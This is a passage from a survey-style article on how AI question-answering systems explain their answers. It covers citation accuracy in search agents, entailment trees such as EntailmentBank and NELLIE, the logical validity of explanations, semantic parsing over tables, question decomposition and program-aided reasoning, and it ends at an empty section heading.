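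These figures are probably at the severe end. The models ran inside the researchers' own agent, not in the companies' products. A language model judged the claims, and uncertain cases counted as unsupported. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the method applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover.

Other measurements are more favorable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, based on tasks from real use of the search engine Perplexity, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues (2026) found insufficient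 support for about 11% of 98,020 individual claims.

Some of the spread comes from the judges. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) examined 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a video. The share of claims that the video did not support ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on which of three judge models checked them. Claims that overstated what was in the video or added a precise detail that wasn't there were more common than outright contradictions. The audit suggests that such details come from the model's stored knowledge, in which case a single cited sentence can mix information from the video with information the video doesn't contain.

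The opposite fault is a claim that rests on a source without citing it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) has separate labels for forms of this fault in deep research systems, where one component often works from another's notes. The final sentence may omit a citation that the notes included, or cite only some of the sources in the notes. The notes may also have lost the citation, leaving the final sentence supported but with no way to trace it to its source.

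Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, found uncited sources in everyday use too. They collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with the search results the systems received. Those results supported most claims in the answers, but for a noticeable share, the support was in a page that the answer did not cite. Claims that none of the results supported probably came from the models' stored knowledge and were often inaccurate. A match with an uncited page doesn't prove that the model took the claim from there, any more than a correct citation does. But a user who sees only the cited links can't find that page or tell such a claim from one that the model supplied from memory.

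## Inference chains from facts to answer

An inference chain arranges supporting facts in steps. Each step shows which statements combine and what follows from them, which a list of facts leaves the reader to work out. A full chain also states the general rule behind each conclusion. Chains usually branch, because a step tends to need two or more statements and each of those may need its own support. Researchers therefore often draw them as trees, with the answer at the root.

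WorldTree's friction question, about two sticks that get warm when rubbed together, shows the difference. One way to turn its five facts into a chain is:

1. A stick is a kind of object, and friction occurs when the surfaces of two objects move against each other. So friction occurs when the surfaces of two sticks move against each other.
2. To rub together means to move against. So friction occurs when someone rubs two sticks together.
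3. Friction raises an object's temperature. So friction warms two sticks when someone rubs them together.
4. Friction is a kind of force. So two sticks getting warm when rubbed together is an example of a force producing heat.

Thayaparan and colleagues describe three roles for the facts in such explanations. Grounding facts, such as "a stick is a kind of object", place specific things in a general category. Linking facts, or lexical glue, connect different wordings, such as "rub together" and "move against". Central facts supply the science, which in this example is the three facts about friction. The most important of these is the rule that friction raises temperature.

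Writing out the steps also shows that a fact is missing. The central rule is about temperature and the answer is about heat, but none of the five facts connects the two. This gap is hard to see in a plain list, and most readers will make the connection without noticing.

### Semantic drift

A chain can go wrong even though each link looks relevant to the one before, a failure that researchers call semantic drift. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) reports an extreme case, in which the question-answering system of the same name produced a proof that cutting wood with a saw requires light. The system started from two true facts, "a saw is used for cutting wood" and "seeing requires light". From the second it derived "saw requires light", presumably because "saw" is also the past tense of "see", and it then combined this with the first to reach its conclusion.

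*Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) gives a subtler example. A language model had to justify the statement that the actor Frank Vincent appeared in several mob films by the director Ralph De Vito. It offered the facts that Vincent appeared in several mob films and that De Vito directed several mob films, but these facts don't show that the films are the same.

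Shared words are a poor guide to which facts belong together. *Multi-hop Inference for Sentence-level TextGraphs* (2018) tested this with 14 exam questions and three collections of text, ranging from 1,364 sentences written for science explanations to 848,920 sentences from Simple Wikipedia. In 9,784 human judgements, only between 0.04% and 3% of the sentence combinations linked by shared words were meaningful.

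Errors also accumulate with length. If each link in a chain has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of six links has only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of being right throughout. *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections* (2019) analyzes such limits mathematically, and its analysis applies to both neural and symbolic systems that work on ordinary language. In *Hybrid Autoregressive Inference for Scalable Multi-hop Explanation Regeneration* (2021), every tested version of the model did worse as the reference explanations got longer. Drift is the likely cause according to the paper, though longer explanations also contain more facts to find.

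### WorldTree and EntailmentBank

*WorldTree* (2018) provided hand-built explanations for about 1,680 science questions from US exams for the third to fifth grades. The facts come from tables that each hold one kind of knowledge, such as what kind of thing something is, its parts or its causes. The second version has 4,376 questions and about 9,000 facts in 82 tables, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021). An explanation contains six facts on average and up to 16.

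Each fact in a WorldTree explanation shares a word with the question, the answer or another fact. These overlaps connect the facts into a graph, but they don't show which facts combine in an inference step or what follows from them. The competition described in *Red Dragon AI at TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task* (2019), which was built on the first version of WorldTree, therefore asked systems to reconstruct the set of facts and not an argument.

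Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, added the missing structure by arranging facts into trees that lead to the answer. Their EntailmentBank contains 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions, built mostly from WorldTree facts. Three trained students wrote the trees in a drag-and-drop tool, usually starting from the facts and writing intermediate conclusions until they reached the answer. A different author then reviewed each step. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the collection took roughly 600 paid hours.

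The trees average 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. (The paper's introduction gives 6.6 and 2.7, but its total of 5,881 steps works out to 3.2 per tree.) Half have one or two steps, and the largest has 17.

A tree of about average size answers the question of whether cheese will melt in the fridge. A model that Dalvi and colleagues had trained on EntailmentBank wrote it, including all the facts. Indented statements support the statement above them:

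```
Cheese will not melt in the refrigerator.
├─ Cold objects do not melt in cold temperatures.
└─ The cheese will remain cold in the refrigerator.
   ├─ Cheese is put in the fridge.
   └─ If something is put in a refrigerator, it will remain cold.
      ├─ If something is put in a cold place, it will remain cold.
      └─ A refrigerator is used for cooling things.
```

A reader who doubts the answer can find the step to dispute. For example, "remain cold" holds only if the cheese was cold to begin with. EntailmentBank allows such steps because it counts a conclusion as entailed if it is one that "a person would typically infer", which is a looser standard than logical proof.

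In a sample of 100 steps, the most common kind replaced one term with another. For example, the premises "a light wave reflects off a reflective object" and "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" lead to the conclusion "a light wave reflects off a mirror". About a third of the steps applied a general rule stated in one of the premises.

Dalvi and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce the annotators' trees when given the answer. When the model received exactly the right facts, 35.3% of its trees matched the reference in every respect. This fell to 25.6% when 15 to 20 irrelevant facts were added, and to 2.9% when a search component had to find the facts in the whole collection. These scores understate correctness, because one set of facts can support several good trees. When people judged 50 trees from the easiest version of the test, they accepted 58%.

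Finding all the facts at the start is difficult because a fact deep in the tree may have little in common with the answer. For example, the proof that an astronaut needs oxygen in a spacesuit uses the fact that a human is a kind of animal. The model in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2022) writes one step at a time and searches again after each, including the step it just wrote in the query. It produced perfect trees 11.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for an earlier model about ten times its size.

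### How Entailer builds a chain

Those models explained an answer they had been given. Entailer, which Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, describe, uses chains to choose the answer. It works by backward chaining, which means starting from a conclusion, looking for premises that would establish it, and then looking for premises that would establish those. For a multiple-choice question, the process is:

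1. Turn each option into a statement, such as "A suit of armor conducts electricity."
2. Have a language model generate several sets of premises that might together imply the statement. One set might be "A suit of armor is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity."
3. Ask the same model whether each premise is true and, separately, whether the statement follows from the premises. Each reply gives a score between 0 and 1.
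4. Multiply these scores to get a proof score for each set, and keep the best set.
5. Try to prove each premise in the same way, and keep the extra step only if it raises the premise's score.
6. Return the option whose proof has the highest score.

Suppose the model directly gives the statement about armor a score of 0.6. If it scores the two premises at 0.95 and 0.98 and the inference step at 0.97, the proof score is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.90. The proof helps because it replaces an uncertain statement with two that the model scores higher. It helps less with a fact that already scores highly, such as that Jupiter is the largest planet.

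Entailer's inference chains gave users an argument to check, but they didn't make the system more accurate. In its best configuration, Entailer answered 75.2% of science questions from OpenBookQA correctly, the same as when the model scored the options directly. Six people judged one-step proofs of 100 correct answers and said the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of cases, compared with 34% for explanations from an earlier system, Macaw.

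Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's chains faithful because the system always selects the answer with the highest-scoring proof, so a lower score for one premise can change the answer. They lost this guarantee when they let the system choose between its proof-based answer and its direct answer according to confidence. For 16.8% of OpenBookQA questions, the chosen answer then did not have the best proof.

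In Tafjord and colleagues' system, the answer follows from the chain only in a limited sense. The same neural network writes the premises, rates their truth and judges whether the conclusion follows, and the chain doesn't show how the network arrived at its scores. Tafjord and colleagues note that their "proofs" lack the guarantees of formal deduction.

The scores matter because a model can generate a chain for almost anything. Without the checks, an early version of Entailer generated the argument that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The checks catch many such chains but not all. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong but the direct method got right. They attributed 33% of these errors to a false premise, 47% to faulty reasoning and 20% to the question itself. One example of faulty reasoning was that cooking food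 requires a fire because cooking requires heat and fire can be used to heat things.

### Proofs that rest on a collection of facts

Entailer stops when it reaches statements that its model rates as true, even without a supporting source, whereas NELLIE must reach facts in a given collection, such as WorldTree. NELLIE combines a language model with Prolog, a programming language for logical search. To prove a statement, it first looks for a WorldTree fact that implies it. If it finds none, it breaks the statement into two premises and tries to prove each one.

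Many reasonable premises have no match in the collection, so NELLIE steers the language model towards ones that might. It can retrieve a fact and have the model generate the other premise needed to complete the step. It can also supply a template based on a WorldTree table, such as "... is a kind of ...". Other models then filter out premises that seem false and steps that don't seem to follow.

NELLIE's proof for the friction question starts with the statement that frictional force between two sticks raises their temperature. The proof uses three WorldTree facts: friction raises an object's temperature, friction occurs when two objects' surfaces move against each other, and a stick is a kind of object. It derives "friction is the force between two sticks moved against each other" from the last two. Neither of those facts includes the premise that friction is a force, so even this good proof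 leaves that premise unstated.

NELLIE answered 71.4% of EntailmentBank's questions correctly, compared with 48.7% for a version of Entailer the same size and 73.2% for a much larger one. Weir and colleagues also checked 50 of the proof trees NELLIE built for correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 had an incomplete step. NELLIE most often answered wrongly because it found no proof of the right option.

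A proof can reach a false conclusion from true facts, as the saw example shows. Another of NELLIE's proofs concluded that planting a tree harms an ecosystem, because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can harm ecosystems. NELLIE may also be too lenient towards long chains, because it scores a proof by its weakest step, whereas Entailer multiplies the scores. A chain with five scores of 0.9 would get 0.9 under NELLIE's rule but only 0.59 under Entailer's.

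TreeWise, a successor from 2024, can also draw its facts from Wikipedia. Weir and colleagues report that it answered 79.2% of EntailmentBank's questions using WorldTree facts and 73.2% using Wikipedia. It answered only 51.3% of HotpotQA questions converted to multiple choice.

More recent work uses trees for more than exam questions. In *ARCHE* (2025), a language model reconstructs the argument in a scientific paper's introduction as a tree, and an automated check sends faulty trees back for correction. The steps follow the philosopher Charles Peirce's three types of inference: deduction; induction, which generalises from cases; and abduction, which infers a hypothesis that would explain an observation. Such a tree shows the argument for a claim, but the claim may still be false.

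### Are good explanations valid arguments?

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It would be natural to expect this of a good chain, and Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, tested whether human-written explanations meet the standard. They translated explanations into first-order logic, a formal language with precise symbols for words such as "all", "some" and "not". They then put each explanation in one of five classes:

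- **Valid and non-redundant:** the conclusion follows, and every premise is necessary.
- **Valid but redundant:** the conclusion follows, but some premises are unnecessary.
- **Missing plausible premise:** the conclusion doesn't follow, but would if the explanation included one more reasonable premise.
- **Logical error:** the explanation confuses "some" with "all", for example, or reverses an "if-then" statement.
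- **No discernible argument:** the conclusion doesn't follow, and there is no obvious repair.

The explanations came from three collections. WorldTree's are the longest. QASC also has science questions, but each of its explanations consists of two facts. In e-SNLI, online workers explained why one sentence implies another, for example why a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument. The table gives the percentage of explanations in each class.

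| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.4 |
| Valid but redundant | 26.5 | 7.8 | 31.4 |
| Missing plausible premise | 38.8 | 21.6 | 17.6 |
| Logical error | 6.1 | 17.6 | 9.8 |
| No discernible argument | 16.3 | 35.3 | 9.8 |
| **All invalid classes** | **61.2** | **74.5** | **37.3** |

e-SNLI does best partly because its problems are easy. Many of its valid explanations just repeat the conclusion. In QASC, one explanation is meant to show that chordates belong to the vertebrates. It states that chordates have a closed circulatory system and that vertebrates have one too, but two groups can share a feature without one belonging to the other. (In fact, vertebrates are a kind of chordate, so the expected answer is backwards.)

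These percentages are rough. The paper describes samples of 100 explanations per collection, but the percentages correspond to fractions of 49 for WorldTree and 51 for the other two. Samples that small could put the totals off by about 13 percentage points either way. The annotators also chose the same class only 72% of the time on average. The results still support the overall finding that many accepted explanations are invalid, but small differences between classes are unreliable.

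### The bean plants

One WorldTree question concerns students who are studying bean plants. It asks which trait is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation has six facts:

1. The type of seed of a plant is an inherited characteristic.
2. Inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired characteristics.
3. An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.
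4. A plant is a kind of organism.
5. A bean plant is a kind of plant.
6. "Trait" is a synonym of "characteristic".

Valentino and colleagues found that the answer doesn't follow from this chain, even though the chain looks complete. Fact 3 means that if a characteristic is acquired, the environment affects it, but the environment might affect inherited characteristics too. The argument needs the reverse, that if the environment affects a characteristic, it is acquired. They consider it fair to read fact 3 this way, as though it were worded "only its acquired characteristics", because everyday generalisations often don't make clear which way the implication runs.

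With that reading, the facts establish that the environment doesn't affect seed type. But the question is about changes in the environment, so the conclusion follows only if we add the premise that if a change in the environment affects a trait, then the environment affects that trait. Valentino and colleagues therefore put the explanation in the "missing plausible premise" class.

### Premises that people leave unstated

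One could reply that people always leave gaps when they explain things. Nobody explaining why seed type stays the same would say that a change in the environment counts as an effect of the environment. Valentino and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to people taking world knowledge for granted. An explanation that stated everything would be tedious and probably harder to follow.

If explanations that lack only a plausible premise count as acceptable, the share of bad ones in WorldTree falls from 61.2% to 22.4%. In e-SNLI the share falls to 19.6%. In QASC it falls only to 52.9%, so more than half of its explanations have problems that a generous reader can't easily fix.

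Accepting a step with an unstated premise is also risky, because the premise may be false. "Cooking requires heat, and fire can be used to heat things" supports the conclusion that cooking requires a fire only if nothing else can provide the heat, which is obviously false once written down. A missing premise is harmless if the reader would accept it on seeing it, so a good way to check a suspicious step is to write out what it assumes.

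The 2024 paper behind TreeWise sets out a procedure for applying this looser standard. It borrows three criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday argument: the premises should be relevant, acceptable and sufficient to make the conclusion reasonable to believe. Annotators scored each step from 1 to 5, and a 4 allowed minor gaps that wouldn't trouble an ordinary reader. They had more than 30 specific conditions to guide them and agreed on 79% of steps before discussing their differences. Agreement was 70% and 61% in two earlier collections, whose annotators had only general instructions.

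Even by this standard, only 27% of about 1,000 steps written by ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored 4 or 5, and 49% contained an irrelevant premise. The models were from 2023, and the sample deliberately included attempts to support wrong answers, so these figures don't measure the failure rate for explanations of correct answers. They do show that the machine-written steps had problems besides unstated common knowledge.

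An automatic test of EntailmentBank gives far lower figures. In *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models translate its steps into first-order logic, then checked them with a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. The prover confirmed only 2.9% of the steps when GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated them, and 7.4% with the best method, a small model trained for the task.

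Much of the difficulty lies in the translation, so these percentages don't measure how many of the steps are valid. A model may translate "ash" as `ash` in one sentence and `ashCloud` in the next, and the prover then treats them as unrelated. When Lee and colleagues tried 16 translations of each sentence and accepted any combination that worked, the rate rose to 32.8%. That rate may be too high, since a mistranslated sentence can make a proof work. Lee and colleagues also class three of EntailmentBank's six common types of step as inductive rather than deductive, so some steps would fail even with a perfect translation.

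### Valid arguments that do not explain

A good explanation can be an invalid argument, and a valid argument from true premises may explain nothing. Philosophers have used a well-known example about a flagpole, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, against Carl Hempel's view that to explain something is to deduce it from general laws and particular circumstances.

Suppose a vertical flagpole casts a shadow 10 metres long on level ground while the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines,

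height = length of shadow × tan(45°) = 10 × 1 = 10 metres.

The pole's height follows validly from a law and two measurements, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high. The pole is that high because someone made it so, and the shadow has no effect on it. The same equation also lets us deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's position. This deduction does explain its conclusion, because the pole causes the shadow by blocking the light. Philosophers such as Wesley Salmon and James Woodward have tied explanation to causation, and *Unification-based Reconstruction of Multi-hop Explanations for Science Questions* (2020) notes their influence on AI research.

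One step in EntailmentBank combines the rule that species with similar characteristics may share a common ancestor with the fact that rhinoceroses and horses have similar characteristics, and concludes that they might share a common ancestor. This is a reasonable inference, but the similarity is evidence of the ancestor, while the ancestor helps explain the similarity. The step would therefore show a student how biologists can tell that the two species have a common ancestor, but not why they have one.

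The collection's guidelines don't exclude such steps. Under them, steps should be entailments that are small, explicit, built up from simpler facts and relevant to the answer, but the premises need not be causes. NELLIE and Entailer likewise check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises explain it.

An explanation may also fail to show why one answer is right and another wrong. Valentino and colleagues found that 26.5% of the WorldTree sample and 49.0% of the QASC sample had more than one plausible option and an explanation that gave no reason to prefer the correct one. In QASC, the problem is partly in the questions, because a program generated the wrong options and some of them are plausible answers.

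The importance of the flagpole objection depends on what the person wants to know. Someone who asks when Erik Watts's father was born needs evidence for a date, and a chain built from two biographical sentences provides it without mentioning any cause. But if the question is why sticks get warm when rubbed together, the person needs the cause, which the friction chain supplies. The survey's definition of a knowledge-based explanation covers both chains.

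## Executable programs

A machine carries out the steps of an executable program, and the final value is the answer, whereas the reader of an inference chain has to accept every step. Running a program requires a set of primitives, such as filtering or counting the rows of a table, and rules for composing them so that one operation can take the result of another as its input. It also requires data and an interpreter, the software that carries out the operations. If any of these parts is missing, the explanation may still describe a computation, but a machine cannot run it.

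### From a table to an answer

*Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) presents a system that answers questions about Wikipedia tables. One example in the paper is a table of the Summer Olympics, shortened here to six rows. The system adds the index column.

| Index | Year | City | Country | Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1896 | Athens | Greece | 14 |
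| 1 | 1900 | Paris | France | 24 |
| 2 | 1904 | St. Louis | USA | 12 |
| 3 | 2004 | Athens | Greece | 201 |
| 4 | 2008 | Beijing | China | 204 |
| 5 | 2012 | London | UK | 204 |

The question is in which year Greece last held the Games. The system translates it into a query, slightly simplified here:

```
R[Year].argmax(Country.Greece, Index)
```

The interpreter works from the inside out:

1. `Country.Greece` selects the rows with Greece in the Country column. The result is rows 0 and 3.
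2. `argmax(..., Index)` keeps whichever of those rows has the largest index, meaning the one furthest down the table. The result is row 3.
3. `R[Year]` looks up the year in that row. The result is 2004, which is the answer.

The same query in SQL, the standard language for databases, is:

```
SELECT Year FROM T
WHERE Index = (SELECT MAX(Index) FROM T WHERE Country = 'Greece');
```

The query shows that the system interpreted "last" as the lowest row, which the answer alone does not show. Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, give a different query for almost the same question, `max(R[Year].Country.Greece)`, which takes the largest year among the Greek rows. Both queries return 2004 because the table lists the Games from oldest to newest. If it listed the newest Games first, the first query would return 1896 and the second would still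 return 2004.

### Semantic parsers

Semantic parsing is the translation of ordinary language into a formal language that a machine can execute. The query above is in lambda DCS, which Liang (2013), in *Lambda Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, introduced as a more compact alternative to an older logical notation, lambda calculus. These two expressions both describe the people who have lived in Seattle:

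```
Lambda calculus:  λx. ∃e. PlacesLived(x, e) ∧ Location(e, Seattle)
Lambda DCS:       PlacesLived.Location.Seattle
```

The first describes every person x for whom there is some event e such that x lived somewhere in e and the location of e was Seattle. The second has the same meaning without the variables. Its dot stands for an operation that Liang calls a join. If b is a relation and u is a set, then

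b.u = the set of every x for which some y in u makes b(x, y) true.

`Country.Greece` is the set of rows that the Country column links to Greece. The operator `R` reverses a relation. `Year` leads from a year to its rows, so `R[Year]` leads from a row to its year. Other operators intersect two sets, count the members of a set or find its largest member.

Lambda DCS queries are short, but few people can read them. Far more people can read SQL, and Berant and colleagues showed how to translate each lambda DCS operator into it. The translation can be long. For example, the lambda DCS query for the city that hosted the earliest Games is `R[City].argmin(Record, Year)`, while their SQL version uses three nested SELECT statements.

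For people who read neither language, Berant and colleagues generate a description in English. Their system builds a query by applying grammar rules, and each rule has a phrase attached, so the system builds the description along with the query. For the Greek question, the result is roughly "maximum of values in column Year where column Country is Greece". This is clumsy, but unlike a summary that a language model writes freely, it always matches the query because the same rules produce both.

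The system also highlights the table cells that the query used. These highlights are quicker to take in than the written description, but less precise. In a table of footballers, a query for values above 4 in the Games column and a query for values of at least 5 but less than 17 produce the same highlights, so readers need the written description to tell them apart.

The first semantic parsers learned from questions that experts had paired with the right query, which is slow and expensive to produce. *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (2011) was among the works that removed this requirement. Its system learned from questions and answers alone and still outperformed the best systems of the time. Pasupat and Liang trained theirs in a similar way:

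1. Generate many candidate queries for a question.
2. Give each candidate a probability, based on features such as whether the word "last" in the question goes with `argmax` in the query.
3. Run the candidates on the table.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the candidates that return the known answer.
5. Adjust the weights of the features to make that total larger.

In symbols, the training maximizes

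p(answer | question, table) = Σ p(query | question, table),

where the sum covers only the queries that return the right answer. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (2016) calls such queries consistent. Any consistent query counts towards the total, including a spurious program that reaches the right answer by accident.

Pasupat and Liang collected 22,033 questions on 2,108 tables. Their system answered 37.1% correctly, compared with 24.3% for a simpler semantic parser and 12.7% for a method based on text search. The test was hard partly because none of its tables appeared in training, so the parser often had to handle new column headings. It did this by trying columns that the question didn't mention. For instance, the query about Greece uses the "Country" column, but the word "country" isn't in the question.

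A few years later, neural networks were writing the queries. Cheng and Lapata (2018), in *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker*, used a small set of functions with more readable names:

| In English | As a query |
|---|---|
| all mountains | `findAll(mountain)` |
| how many mountains there are | `count(findAll(mountain))` |
| the highest mountain | `argmax(findAll(mountain), mountain_altitude)` |
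| Obama's eldest daughter | `argmax(daughterOf(Obama), ageOf)` |

At each step, the grammar of the query language limited what the network could generate next. This ensured that every query would run, though not that it was the right one.

### Question decomposition

A query depends on the particular database it runs on. Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *BREAK It Down*, wanted a format that would work for questions about texts and images too. Their Question Decomposition Meaning Representation, or QDMR, is a numbered list of steps in restricted English. A reference such as #1 stands for the result of an earlier step. This is the decomposition of a question about which authors have more than 500 papers, with the type of operation in brackets:

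1. Return authors (select)
2. Return papers of #1 (project, which looks up something related to each item)
3. Return the number of #2 for each of #1 (group)
4. Return #1 where #3 is more than 500 (comparative)

QDMR has 13 such operations. Others filter, sort, do arithmetic or find what two sets have in common.

Wolfson and colleagues' Break dataset contains decompositions of 83,978 questions from ten earlier datasets, including HotpotQA. The 64 paid workers who wrote them had passed a test but weren't programmers. They saw only the question, not the text, image or database that held the answer. They could use only words from the question, 66 common words such as "if" and "for each", and references to earlier steps.

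Experts checked 500 decompositions and accepted 97.4%. One they rejected was for a question about private institutions founded after 1990. The worker correctly made one list of institutions founded after 1990 and another of private institutions, but then took their union, which also includes public institutions founded after 1990 and private ones founded earlier. A reader can find this mistake from the steps alone, without knowing anything about the institutions.

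QDMR steps cannot be executed directly. A simple set of rules can recover the operations from the English, and did so without error for 93.1% of a sample of 350. But the result still contains phrases from the question where a real query would have the names of tables and columns. For example, "Papers of #1" does not specify which table records who wrote what. Wolfson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an idealized database that contains everything the question mentions. A text or an image has no columns to name, so some other system must carry out each step.

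Thayaparan and colleagues class Break as operational, but a QDMR decomposition meets their definition only after someone has added the missing parts.

Wolfson and colleagues added them for HotpotQA. One of its questions asks for the name of the daughter in a sitcom, and identifies the sitcom only by the fact that the actor who played Professor Sprout in *Harry Potter* played a mother in it. Their system, BreakRC, handles such a question as follows:

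1. It searches Wikipedia for the first step, finding who played Professor Sprout, and a neural network reads the answer off the retrieved paragraphs.
2. It puts that name in place of #1 in the second step and searches again, this time for the sitcom.
3. It puts the sitcom in place of #2 and searches for the daughter's name.

BreakRC uses ordinary code to compare numbers or dates and a neural network for all the reading. The table gives answer F1 scores when the system had to find the paragraphs itself. The decompositions came from either the human workers or a model that Wolfson and colleagues trained to write them.

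| System | Human decompositions | Model's decompositions |
|---|---|---|
| BreakRC answers step by step | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| BreakRC finds paragraphs, another model answers | 52.4 | 49.3 |
| The other model alone, without decompositions | 43.3 | 43.3 |

The most accurate system is a poor example of an operational explanation because its steps don't produce the answer. It runs them only to collect paragraphs, and a separate model then answers the original question directly. The steps explain how the system found its evidence, but their output may even contradict the answer. When the steps did produce the answer, human decompositions improved the results only slightly and the model's decompositions made them worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BreakRC, which couldn't carry out some operations, including yes-or-no steps, and whose reader had no training on HotpotQA. A manual check also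 accepted only 54% of the model's decompositions.

Break's annotations can't show where such a run went wrong. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) points out that the annotations include correct answers only for the whole question, not for the intermediate steps.

### Language models that write code

In November 2022, two groups independently proposed having a language model answer questions by writing programs in Python, a general-purpose programming language. Both used Codex, an OpenAI model already trained on large amounts of code, and put a few worked examples in its input instead of training a model for the task.

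Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, short for program-aided language models, give the example of a bakery that baked 200 loaves, sold 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and took back 6 unsold ones from a grocery store. The question is how many loaves it had left. A program in their style would be:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39                      # 132
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned    # 74
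```

The usual alternative was chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in words and does the arithmetic itself. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Codex solved 65.6% this way and 72.0% by writing programs for an interpreter to run. When Gao and colleagues had the model write a program and predict its result without running it, the score fell to 23.2%, not far above the 19.7% it got by answering immediately. Most of the benefit of writing programs therefore came from running them.

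Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, explain why it helps to have a program do the calculations instead of the model. Errors accumulate in a long calculation as they do in a long inference chain, so a model that gets 90% of additions right has only about a 0.5% chance of getting 50 in a row right. A program can do all 50 with a short loop. Their method raised Codex's average score on seven datasets of mathematical and financial questions from 56.7% to 68.9%. The gain was largest on questions about company accounts, where the numbers run into millions. On FinQA, one of these datasets, the score rose from 40.4% to 64.5%.

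Writing the program in small steps also helped. When Chen and colleagues had the model write a single equation for the interpreter to solve instead, its score on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 45.8%.

These results are from 2022, and the gap on easy problems soon narrowed. GPT-4, which Chen and colleagues added later, solved 97.2% of GSM8K problems with programs and 92.0% without. On FinQA, it still did clearly better with programs, scoring 74.0% against 58.2%.

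### Code execution in current systems

All three families have successors in systems that choose each step as they go. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, ordinary software that calls the model, runs the tools it selects and gives it the results. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write and run Python while working on an answer. Database assistants such as Databricks Genie and Snowflake's Cortex Analyst turn an employee's question into SQL and run it on the company's data, so they do the job of a semantic parser with a language model in place of a hand-built grammar. Search agents such as Search-R1 still use question decomposition, breaking a question into searches without listing every step in advance.

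Training has also changed, and *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the history into three stages. In 2022 and 2023, researchers mostly relied on prompts, as with PAL and Program of Thoughts. They then trained models on examples of tool use, and since 2024 they have increasingly used reinforcement learning. One such method, ReTool, teaches a model when to use a tool instead of relying on its internal knowledge. Another, SimpleTIR, trains reasoning and tool use together.

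This flexibility affects what a program explains. In PAL, the system ran the code once, at the end, and the interpreter's output was the answer. In an agent, the model reads the output and then writes a reply, so it can misreport the result or add claims that no program computed. Chen and colleagues' method already had a small version of this problem. On a multiple-choice question about when two trains meet, the program returned 2.05, the number of hours after 11 a.m. The model then converted that to a clock time, 1:03 p.m., and picked the matching option, steps that the interpreter did not carry out.

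### What execution guarantees

If the answer is exactly what the interpreter returned, the explanation comes with three guarantees that neither a set of supporting facts nor an inference chain written in English can offer.

The program and the data determine the answer. Given the query and the six-row Olympics table, 2004 is the only possible result. The meaning of each operation is fixed in advance, so nobody has to judge whether a step is convincing, as the annotators of EntailmentBank did.

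Anyone can also repeat the run and get the same answer. This requires the same data and the same version of the software, and a program that doesn't depend on random numbers, the current time or a website that may change. A call to a language model inside the program can break the guarantee too, since the model may reply differently the next time. (Repeating someone else's run also means executing code that a model wrote, which could delete files. Chen and colleagues blocked their model from importing any extra software for this reason.)

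Finally, a changed input has a predictable effect. If the grocery store had returned 7 loaves, the bakery program would return 75. Adding a row for the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro to the Olympics table would not change the answer about Greece, and anyone can work this out from the query before running it. Berant and colleagues consider this predictability the main reason to want a correct query rather than just a correct answer. In their example, a user wants the average price of the top five stocks on Wall Street every day, and a correct query keeps working after any single answer is out of date.

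A model that calculates in words is less predictable. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random one of up to seven digits, Codex's score with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 65.6% to just over 20%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model wrote nearly the same reasoning for both versions of the question, so its main problem was the arithmetic.

With programs, the score fell only from 72.0% to about 61%. The interpreter adds seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones, so arithmetic errors don't explain this smaller drop. The guarantee applies only to running the same program on new data, but the model wrote a new program for each altered question, and some of those programs may have been worse. Some questions may also have stopped making sense with a huge number in them.

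### What execution does not guarantee

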